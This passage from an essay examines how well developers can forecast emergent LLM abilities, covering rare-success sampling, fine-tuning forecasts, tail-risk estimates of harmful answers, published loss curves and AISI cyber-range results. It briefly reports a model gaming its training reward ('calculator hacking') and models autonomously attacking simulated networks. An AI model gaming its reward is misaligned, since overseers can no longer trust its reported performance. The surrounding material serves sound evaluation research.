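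NeuNeu also can't forecast a run that hasn't started, which is what OpenAI and Meta tried to do, and it extends each run by only a factor of five. Hu and colleagues tested it only on tasks where the model picks an answer, and they note that results may differ on tasks where the model has to write one. Still, a forecast made one-fifth of the way through a run would leave a developer time to stop. The method is weakest for abilities that are still at chance by then. NeuNeu may recognize the kind of plateau that usually precedes a rise, but it can learn to do so only from tasks on which other models have already improved.

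Even with better formulas and proxies, forecasters still have to choose the right one for each task. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) compared three methods on the training run of a 7-billion-parameter model. On ARC Challenge, the exponential was off by about 13 percentage points, the sigmoid by 7, and a proxy chosen to replace the loss by 2. On ARC Easy, which has easier questions of the same type, the exponential was almost exactly right and the proxy was off by 5. The results on one test would not have shown which method was best for the other.

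### Averages and single abilities

An average score over many tasks, like loss, is easier to forecast than the score on a single task, partly because errors in opposite directions cancel. But if forecasts for 17 tasks each missed by about 20 per cent, independently, the forecast for the average would still miss by about 5 per cent, because such errors shrink only with the square root of the number of tasks. Gadre and colleagues' best result, a miss of 0.05 per cent, was therefore probably lucky. The much larger miss when they left out one model also suggests this.

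A developer could also predict the average score almost perfectly and completely miss the one change in ability that mattered. If a model goes from 0 to 100 per cent on one task out of 17, the average rises by 6 points. With 100 tasks, it rises by only 1 point, which is well within the error of the ladder forecasts.

Some individual abilities are predictable too, as HumanEval and the ladder experiments show. In every successful case, though, the forecasters had models that could already do part of the task. OpenAI left out problems that its small models never solved, Gadre and colleagues left out tasks on which small models were near chance, Bhagia and colleagues changed the format until small models could handle it, and Meta used scores from larger models. These forecasts can predict how fast an ability will grow once it has begun to appear, but not when an ability that no model has yet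 shown will first appear. To predict that, a developer needs some sign of progress while the test score is still flat.

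## Detecting an ability before it shows in test scores

A model that solves a certain kind of problem once in 10,000 attempts will almost certainly score zero on a test with 100 such problems. To detect progress that such a test misses, researchers have sampled a model's answers many thousands of times or given it some training on the task. Related work estimates how often a finished model will do something rare once millions of people use it.

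### Counting rare successes

If a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a model succeeds in 1 of every 10,000 attempts on average, the chance of seeing at least one success is 63 per cent with 10,000 attempts and 95 per cent with about 30,000. A single success shows only that the rate isn't zero. The typical error in an estimated rate is about $1/\sqrt{r}$ of its value, where $r$ is the number of successes. Reducing the error to about 30 per cent therefore takes about ten successes, or 100,000 attempts, and reducing it to 10 per cent takes a million attempts.

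This effort pays off if the rate rises steadily with scale. Under the assumptions that Schaeffer and colleagues made about exact match, the success rate of a model with $N$ parameters follows

$$p = e^{-cN^{-\alpha}},$$

where $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants, and every doubling of $N$ shrinks $-\ln p$ by the same fraction. In the invented figures below, a developer has measured three small models and found that $-\ln p$ fell by a fifth each time.

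| Parameters | $-\ln p$ | Success rate | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 11.5 | 0.001% | measured |
| 200 million | 9.2 | 0.01% | measured |
| 400 million | 7.4 | 0.06% | measured |
| 800 million | 5.9 | 0.28% | forecast |
| 1.6 billion | 4.7 | 0.9% | forecast |
| 3.2 billion | 3.8 | 2.3% | forecast |
| 12.8 billion | 2.4 | 8.9% | forecast |

Every model below 1.6 billion parameters would probably score zero on an ordinary test of 100 questions. Yet the developer can forecast a rate of 2.3 per cent for a model eight times larger than any yet measured. The forecast is still useful if the measurements are somewhat wrong. If the first rate was measured 30 per cent too low and the third 30 per cent too high, a curve through those two points would give 3.7 per cent instead. It is riskier to assume that the rate will keep rising steadily.

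Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, tested early detection with a method they call PassUntil. They sampled a model's answers to each question until one or two were right, or gave up after about 100,000 attempts. The success rate is the number of right answers divided by the number of attempts. They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and used the models up to 1.5 billion to forecast the success rate of the largest. Because success rates on easy questions approach 100 per cent while those on hard questions have barely begun to rise, they fitted a separate curve to each question and averaged the results. For questions that the small models hardly ever solved, they estimated the success rate from the loss on the right answer.

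| Test | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.987% | 5.990% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.402% | 4.279% |
| Date Understanding | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Emoji Movie (naming films from emoji) | 0.311% | 0.261% |

The first forecast is almost perfect, but the last is 19 per cent too high, so the first one's accuracy was probably partly luck. The extrapolation was also short: the largest model used only about 2.6 times as much compute as the next one down, since the amount of training text grew in proportion to model size. On two of the tests, the largest model still succeeded less than once in 200 attempts. These results show that researchers can track an ability while normal tests can't detect it, but not that the same curve holds until the ability becomes reliable.

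On other tasks, the curve did not hold even over this range. Hu and colleagues tried eight tasks in which the examples in the prompt follow deliberately odd patterns. On five, the success rate rose faster than the formula allows, so a forecast from the smaller models would have been too low, which is the more dangerous error. On the other three, the smallest one or two models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts.

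If every step of a long task follows the formula, $-\ln p$ for the whole task is a sum of terms that shrink at different speeds. The slowest term eventually dominates and progress slows, so long chains of steps don't explain the acceleration. A forecast for a long task such as breaking into a network would then overestimate the success rate. Hu and colleagues suggest that the acceleration occurs because a model may contain two mechanisms for the same task, one of which starts out weaker but improves faster and takes over. A curve with two mechanisms fits their data better, but they fitted it afterwards and didn't test it on predictions. If they are right, a small model's rare successes may come from a different mechanism than the one that will matter in a large model.

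PassUntil doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, because lucky guesses hide any small improvement. For the same reason, the researchers had to remove titles that were common words from the film test. The method also needs an easy way to check each answer, which is possible for 100,000 short programs run on a computer but not for 100,000 pathogen designs tested in a laboratory.

A developer who cannot run so many attempts might extrapolate from a few. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) tested ways to predict how often a model will solve a problem at least once in up to 1,000 attempts. Fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes did particularly badly, often predicting success rates above 100 per cent.

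### What a record of failures proves

If a model fails all $n$ attempts at a task, the upper limit on its true success rate is roughly $3/n$ at 95 per cent confidence, for large $n$. At that confidence, 30,000 failures rule out any rate above 1 in 10,000, but ten failures are compatible with a rate as high as 26 per cent.

Tests of dangerous abilities often involve long tasks and few attempts. Evaluators may divide a task into milestones, start the model just before each one, and run it a few times from there. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, worked out what can be concluded about the whole task if the model fails every time. Suppose a model fails ten times at each of four milestones, and the developer wants 97.5 per cent confidence that the model's chance of finishing the task is at most 1 per cent. If every failure in real use sends the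 model back to the beginning, the developer can have that confidence for up to 169 attempts, counting each try at one milestone as an attempt. If the model keeps its progress after a failure, the limit is only 10 attempts. The difference matters for hacking, where an intruder who has gained a foothold can often keep it. The calculation also assumes that the milestones are no easier to pass in real use than in the test, which the test cannot establish.

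### Fine-tuning smaller models

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct attempt to find the point of emergence in advance. It compares models that were fine-tuned, meaning trained further on examples of one task, with models that see only a few examples in the prompt. The fine-tuned models rise above chance at a higher loss, which means the ability can be detected in a weaker model. Fine-tuning on more examples moved the point further towards weaker models.

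To turn this into a forecast, they took copies of a model saved at different points in its pretraining, and fine-tuned each copy on several different amounts of data. For each amount $D$, they described the score as flat until the pretraining loss $L$ falls to some value $E$, and as a straight line after that:

$$\text{Score} = B + A\,\max(E(D)-L,\;0).$$

Here $B$ is the score before the rise and $A$ is its slope. They described the movement of the threshold by

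$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C,$$

with constants $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$. Finally, they extended this curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gave them the loss at which a model should start to succeed without fine-tuning.

The researchers fitted the curves to 3-billion-parameter copies of OpenLLaMA, a public model, and checked the forecasts on versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. None of the small copies did meaningfully better than chance without fine-tuning. On all four tests, the forecast loss was within 0.1 of the actual loss. They then left out the most advanced of the small copies to see how early a forecast could succeed.

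| Test | How much more compute the first model with the ability needed |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

This contradicts premise 4 of the argument for a cap, at least for small increases in scale, because the researchers predicted the scale at which an ability would appear using only models that lacked it. As Snell and colleagues point out, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's programming scores over a much larger, thousandfold increase, but its small models could already sometimes solve those problems.

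The figures are also somewhat generous. They count from the earliest successful forecast, although on GSM8K a later forecast, made with more data, narrowly failed. The allowed error of 0.1 in loss is also fairly large. In another experiment, Snell and colleagues calculated that lowering the loss of Meta's Llama 2 by 0.15 would require increasing its size from 70 billion to about 325 billion parameters. Many of their forecasts were much closer than 0.1, but one that barely passed could have missed by a factor of two or more in model size.

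The Llama 2 experiment used APPS, a set of hard programming problems on which even the 70-billion-parameter model succeeded only 0.16 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning again shifted the threshold, and the forecast was that the ability would emerge at 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this because Meta never released a Llama 2 model of that size.

Loss thresholds move when the training data changes, but fine-tuning may help with this problem. A second version of OpenLLaMA, trained on different text, acquired the MMLU ability at a higher loss than the first, measured on a common sample of text. Snell and colleagues predicted this from the small copies alone. A developer who changes the data can therefore make a new forecast from new small models, but the larger model must still use the same data as the small ones.

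It is unclear why fine-tuning reveals an ability early. It may speed up a change that further pretraining would have produced, or it may bring out an ability that the model already has. In the second case, the result also shows a present risk, because anyone who steals the model can fine-tune it too. For a model that anyone can download, the threshold that matters may be the loss at which fine-tuned copies succeed.

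The method needs training examples, and the smallest useful number is often several hundred. For a dangerous task that no model has yet done, good examples may not exist, and collecting them could be hazardous. Snell and colleagues also expect fine-tuning to be less effective for agents that have to combine many different skills.

### Rare behaviour in large deployments

A developer may test a model on a thousand queries and then release it to people who send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe a method developed at Anthropic for using a small test to forecast rare behaviours after release. For each test query, they measure the probability that the model's answer shows some unwanted behaviour, such as explaining how to make chlorine gas. Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Extreme-value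 theory, which engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records, suggests how the highest probability should grow with the number of queries.

The calculation resembles the one for rare successes, with the number of queries in place of the number of parameters. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability of the behaviour that only one query in $n$ reaches. Then $-\ln Q(n)$ shrinks by a constant fraction with every tenfold increase in $n$. Suppose the worst query in 100 produces the behaviour one time in a million, and the worst in 1,000 produces it one time in 10,000. Then $-\ln Q$ has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Two more steps bring it to 4.1, so the worst query in 100,000 should produce the behaviour about 1.7 per cent of the time. The relationship between $-\ln Q(n)$ and $n$ is a straight line on a log-log plot, and Jones and colleagues fit that line to the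 ten highest probabilities in the test set.

The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 queries to forecast the probability of a harmful answer to the worst of 90,000, and came within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. In most of these tests they measured the probability of one particular sentence, which takes little compute. In a smaller and more realistic test, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key piece of information. The typical error in that test was a factor of about 1.5.

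This method extrapolates to larger numbers of queries on one fixed model, so a developer can't use it to predict what a larger model will do. It also mostly measures willingness to answer, since a model that refuses a request 9,999 times and answers it once already has the knowledge. The result is relevant to detecting an ability, but it would help locate the scale at which an ability appears only if a developer repeated the measurement on successive models and found a trend.

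Later work can measure rare events with fewer samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered version, and weight each answer by how much more or less likely it was under the original. This lets them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also found that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to only 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74 per cent of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. Harmless-looking changes of wording could raise the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the probability for another.

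That technique requires access to the model's internals. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use only the model's answers in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They keep the prompts that produced the most extreme behaviour, search for similar ones, and repeat. If they keep the most extreme tenth each round, four rounds reach events with a probability of 1 in 10,000. They used as few as 200 evaluations per estimate, on models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But they studied excessive length and repetition, which vary by degree. If an ability shows no partial success, there are no intermediate results to guide the search.

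### Limits the methods share

All these methods need a behaviour that somebody has already named and can recognize. Sampling needs a check for right answers, fine-tuning needs examples of them, and the deployment forecasts need a definition of the behaviour. At best, the methods help locate a known ability, and they can't identify which new kinds of ability a larger model will have. Forecasts from internal precursors have the same limit, even though *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* reports advance notice equal to about 15 per cent of a training run's length in small models.

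The forecasts also cover only modest increases in compute. A developer who increased compute threefold at a time could renew a fine-tuning forecast before each step, at least for tasks like MMLU, but a tenfold increase would go beyond anything Snell and colleagues tested. Luck in training, which Baherwani and colleagues observed in small models, adds error. A change in training method can also invalidate a forecast that worked before. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes forecasts made from transcripts of tests that models already pass. When calibrated on earlier models, these forecasts underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models in early 2025.

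A method from OpenAI partly avoids the need to name a behaviour before testing for it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model, had a new model write the next reply, and searched the replies for misbehaviour of any kind. Their predicted rates for known types of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release, although the worst prediction was 21 times too low. The open-ended search would have found "calculator hacking", a new way of gaming the training reward, before the release of GPT-5.1. But the search can reliably find only behaviour that occurs in at least about 3 in 100,000 conversations, and developers can use it only after training the model.

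## Loss records published by OpenAI and Anthropic

Researchers have mostly used small or public models to test forecasts based on loss, because frontier developers usually keep their models' losses secret. But on 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, in Pachocki's essay. Anthropic published a loss curve for its Claude models on 4 December. Outsiders can now compare the losses of many frontier models with the capabilities those models turned out to have.

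### OpenAI's thirteen models

OpenAI tested the base version of each model, before post-training, on the same sample of internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. According to Pachocki, GPT-3.5 has a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on this sample and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

Converted into the (geometric) average probability of the right token, $e^{-L}$, the losses compare as follows.

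| Model | Loss | Average probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| Model that began the mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

This probability rose only from 40 to 47 per cent while models went from ordinary homework help to new mathematics, but small differences per token multiply over a passage. The drop in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 is 0.15 per token, or 15 over 100 tokens, so the newer model gives a typical 100-token passage of code about $e^{15}$, or 3 million, times as much probability as GPT-4 did.

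Pachocki doesn't say which abilities he expects at 0.68 to 0.70. The middle of that range is 0.07 below 0.76, and GPT-4 was 0.08 below GPT-3.5, so it is reasonable to expect a noticeable improvement. But the forecast would be hard to prove wrong, because a model that reaches 0.69 will surely do something new, and people can always call it transformative. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming scores was much easier to check because it included a number for a particular test.

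Eliezer Yudkowsky responded that nobody had predicted which abilities would fall where on this axis. This is a little unfair to outsiders, who could not have done so because the axis is measured on private code. The GPT-4 forecast also shows that OpenAI could predict at least one ability, though small models already had some of it. Yudkowsky's remark seems right for new mathematics, since Pachocki published the figure of 0.76 only after the ability had appeared there.

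### Why loss has fallen faster since early 2026

Cotra and Denain work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. They plotted the 13 losses against release dates and fitted two straight lines, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased OpenAI model out of the fit. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten times.

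The range is wide partly because the years before 2026 don't look much like a straight line. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, within about a year. Two years later, the reasoning model o3 had a loss of 0.902, only 0.008 lower than GPT-4's. GPT-4.5, a larger model from the same period as o3, reached 0.876. The figure of 0.022 a year therefore averages a large drop, a long period of little change, and one exception. There are also at most about six models after the break.

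How soon OpenAI reaches Pachocki's range depends heavily on which rate continues. The middle row of the table below uses the average rate since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Loss has fallen by at least 0.15 since then, or about 0.041 a year.

| Fall in loss per year | Time from 0.76 to 0.70 | Time from 0.76 to 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.022 (before 2026) | 2.7 years | 3.6 years |
| 0.041 (average since GPT-4) | 1.5 years | 2.0 years |
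| 0.156 (since February 2026) | 5 months | 6 months |

The most mundane explanation for why loss began falling faster is that several delayed improvements arrived together. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a collection of comments on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By gw's estimate, GPT-6.2 Astra followed Spud by five or six months. Outsiders usually estimate that a developer's largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI had time to fix its problems and then scale up in a few overlapping steps, using computing power it already had. gw doesn't claim to know this happened, but considers it the default explanation and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

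AI may also have begun to speed up the research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks that AI labour has made AI research about twice as fast. That estimate concerns AI progress in general, not OpenAI's loss, but it suggests that AI assistance alone is not enough. Doubling the speed of research would explain a doubling of the slope, but METR's lowest figure for the increase is a factor of four. Pachocki also expects that many fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, in which case most of any such effect would come after the break.

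If OpenAI was catching up, the fall should slow once it has used up the backlog, perhaps to about the average in the middle row. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the fall should stay fast or get faster. There have been too few models since the break to tell yet which is happening.

The philosopher Toby Ord has raised a third possibility, that the shape of the graph is an artifact of how OpenAI measured loss. Recent models train with more emphasis on code, so they may have improved more on OpenAI's code than on text in general. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that the break is an artifact but mentions two other weaknesses: the small amount of held-out text and a change of tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens).

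Changing the tokenizer can change the loss even if the model predicts the text equally well. Suppose the negative logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to a file add up to 240. If the tokenizer splits the file into 300 tokens, the loss is 240/300, or 0.80. If it splits the file into 250 longer tokens, the loss is 0.96. GPT-4o's tokenizer has about twice the vocabulary of GPT-4's, and a larger vocabulary usually means fewer tokens. If OpenAI did not correct for this, GPT-4o's loss looks too high next to GPT-4's, and pretraining improved more in 2023 and 2024 than the graph suggests. The uncorrected change would exaggerate the break, but it could not explain the fall during 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

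Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured the loss of 19 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on code, web text and miscellaneous other text, all written after the models' training data ended. Losses on the three types correlated strongly, and the main result hardly changed from one to another, so loss on code was a fair guide to loss in general for these models. OpenAI's models could be different, especially since its test used code from a single company.

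### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's data also make it less likely that emergence is purely a measurement artifact. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the losses of the company's models, starting with the first Claude model in 2023. The curve ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to a Chinese report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, on overall capability.

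METR updated its analysis after Anthropic published the curve, as Techkoll describes. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI. METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. That fits gw's explanation quite well, since a company that had not fallen behind in pretraining would have less catching up to do, but it doesn't rule out some effect of AI assistance at both companies.

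Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable, not their values. Researchers can remove the effect of tokenizers by dividing the total loss by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens. The difference in data is harder to correct for, because some code is more predictable. A file of standard settings will give a lower loss than an unusual algorithm, whichever model is tested. A proper comparison would require both companies to test their models on the same text, which neither had used in training.

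Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 therefore doesn't apply to Claude. An Anthropic model with a loss of 0.69 on Anthropic's code might be far ahead of OpenAI's models or far behind them.

### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Even within one company, models with the same loss can differ greatly in ability. To compare them, Kaplan uses a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The Japanese news site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures from Kaplan's article:

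| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores on Anthropic's version of the index are 22 points apart, which is more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Epoch AI's own scores also differ widely, at 128.8 for GPT-4o and 147.1 for o3. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had similar losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

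Kaplan attributes such gains to large-scale reinforcement learning, which greatly improved the models while hardly changing their loss. The o-series models learned to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, which Pachocki notes does not reduce perplexity. Loss measures how well a model predicts the next token immediately, without first writing out any reasoning.

Loss can still be a good guide to ability among models with similar post-training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, remarks on how well log-perplexity still tracks the performance that users perceive. Loss also avoids a problem with exams, which stop distinguishing between models once they get nearly everything right. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

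Ivanov's study of open-weight models gives a rough idea of how much progress loss misses. It covers reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a formula of the form

$$\text{ECI} = a - bL + ct,$$

where $L$ is the loss of the base model, $t$ is the release date, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants. The date stands in for everything that improves over time other than pretraining loss. The formula accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year, with a range of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so about half of their progress would have happened with no improvement in loss at all.

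OpenAI's share was evidently much higher between GPT-4o and o3, when loss barely changed. Nineteen models is a small sample, and Ivanov is not sure that the result applies to closed models. But both datasets suggest that models with the same loss become more capable each year.

### Breaks in the capability indexes

The trends in the capability indexes also changed, but at different times from the trend in loss. Epoch AI found that the highest score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had risen by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models. After OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, the highest score rose by 14 points a year.

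Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether this change was real using four measures of capability: the ECI, the length of the software tasks that models can complete, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight types of curve to the early data, from a straight line to one that shoots up to infinity, and checked how well each predicted the following six months. It then repeated the test, adding one data point at a time. On every measure except WeirdML, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

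WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and reinforcement learning has not focused on tasks like that. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in the trend would have been hard to detect. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI warns that abilities that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

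The blogger nostalgebraist looked at each company separately, in a comment collected in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, and found that the 2024 break was mostly OpenAI's. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models did not increase until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Many people attribute the later break to AI agents that help with the research, but nobody gave that reason for the earlier one, because agents were not good enough in 2024. nostalgebraist suspects that both breaks have the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, each company sped up once, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice.

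It is uncertain whether Anthropic's break is a change of slope. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's capability scores with different selections of models. A single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep, fits the data quite well. METR had argued against a jump alone but had not ruled out this combination. With so few models, the choice of which to include can determine whether progress looks like a step or a steeper line.

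OpenAI's two records are even harder to reconcile. Its capability scores sped up in late 2024, while its loss was flat. Its loss then sped up in February 2026, but METR sees no break in capability around then in either the ECI or its own METR Capability Index. Epoch AI's scores for OpenAI's models are consistent with this for the first half of the year. OpenAI's best score rose by about 12 points between December 2024 and December 2025 and by about 7 in the next seven months, nearly the same rate.

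In a research note of 5 December, summarized by Techkoll, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest that a model's score depends both on how well it predicts a single token and on how well it uses many output tokens, for instance to reason or correct its own mistakes. Base-model loss measures only the first. The ECI and METR's index reflect both, because models can use output tokens flexibly when tested. On this view, better use of tokens could have raised OpenAI's scores while loss was flat. Later, lower loss could have contributed more while the use of tokens improved more slowly, keeping scores on much the same trend.

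This explanation is plausible and fits the comparison of GPT-4o with o3. However, it would be something of a coincidence for the two contributions to add up to a steady line, and the researchers offer the explanation only as a hypothesis. METR says that its notes get less review than its reports and don't necessarily represent the organization's view. Comparing models on questions they have to answer immediately, without reasoning first, would be one way to test the explanation. If it is right, those scores should show a break in early 2026.

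### Sharpness, location and kind

OpenAI's losses alone don't show how sharply an ability appears. To measure that, OpenAI would have to give every model the same test of one ability and plot the scores against loss. It has reported only that one model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. A proof is either correct or incorrect, so the ability could seem to arrive more suddenly than it did, as with exact-match scoring. OpenAI also changed the training data and post-training between models, and probably used more computing power on each hard problem, so even a clear jump between neighbouring models would not show which change had caused it.

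The series is more informative about the loss at which abilities appear, though less than a precise figure like 0.76 suggests. It places the start of the mathematical results between 0.76 and the loss of the last model that couldn't produce them, but that range applies only to the post-training OpenAI was using at the time. A very rough calculation indicates the size of the error. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the capability score rose by 10 points. At that rate, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 correspond to a fall in loss of about 0.06, which is also the distance from 0.76 to 0.70, the upper edge of Pachocki's range. Another advance in post-training as large as the one behind o3 could therefore give a model at 0.76 the abilities Pachocki expects at 0.70.

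No one outside OpenAI can convert 0.70 into an amount of compute either. Raschka would like to see the same graph with training compute instead of dates on the horizontal axis. Without that graph, we don't know the floor $E$ in the scaling law for this text, and the compute estimate depends heavily on it. Suppose, as in the invented scaling law, that each tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the loss above the floor. Lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 then takes about 25 times as much compute if the floor is 0.50, and about 380 times as much if it is 0.60.

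New training methods would reduce both figures, and evidently have already done so at Anthropic. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, each took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, and in many cases far less. Meta's largest Llama 3 model took $3.8\times10^{25}$ FLOP to train in 2024 and is far weaker.

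An index such as the ECI has a similar problem with locating a new ability. For its mathematics index, Epoch AI estimates the chance that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly as

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the ability of the model, $b_j$ is the difficulty of the question, and $a_j$ is how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. If a developer knew the difficulty of a dangerous task on this scale, the trend in $\theta$ would give a forecast of when models would manage it. But, as with the midpoint of a sigmoid, the developer can estimate $b_j$ only from models that sometimes succeed.

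Neither company's curve shows which kinds of abilities will come next, because each point is an average over the whole text. OpenAI could learn more by publishing the loss on separate types of passage, such as those where the next token depends on a long calculation or on knowledge of security flaws. That would show where its models were improving fastest, but it would not reveal an ability that reinforcement learning adds later, or one that nobody has thought to look for.

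## Dangerous-capability tests and forecasts compared with outcomes

Hacking is the dangerous ability with the fullest public record, because a computer can check whether an attack worked and testers can repeat the same tests on successive models. Much of that record comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that has tested frontier models since 2023. Many of its tests are short exercises in which a model exploits a single weakness to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73 per cent of the time.

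A real intrusion takes dozens of consecutive steps, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish without human help. These ranges come closer than any other public test to showing whether a dangerous ability appears suddenly.

### An attack in 32 steps

The Last Ones, one of AISI's first two ranges, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. AISI divided the attack into 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. To complete a run, a model must finish all 32 steps using at most 100 million tokens. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs.

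The change was less abrupt when counted in steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, while the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the older Opus 4.5 got about as far as GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that stalled around step 11.

To see how many complete runs we should expect from these averages, suppose that every step is equally hard and that a run ends at the first failure. If $p$ is the chance of getting through a step, then

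$$\text{average steps} = \sum_{k=1}^{32} p^k = \frac{p\,(1-p^{32})}{1-p}, \qquad \text{share of runs completed} = p^{32}.$$

| Model | Average steps | Implied chance of passing each step | Implied share of complete runs | Actual complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | about 11 | 92% | 8% | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | 95% | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 22 | 98% | 46% | 3 of 10 |

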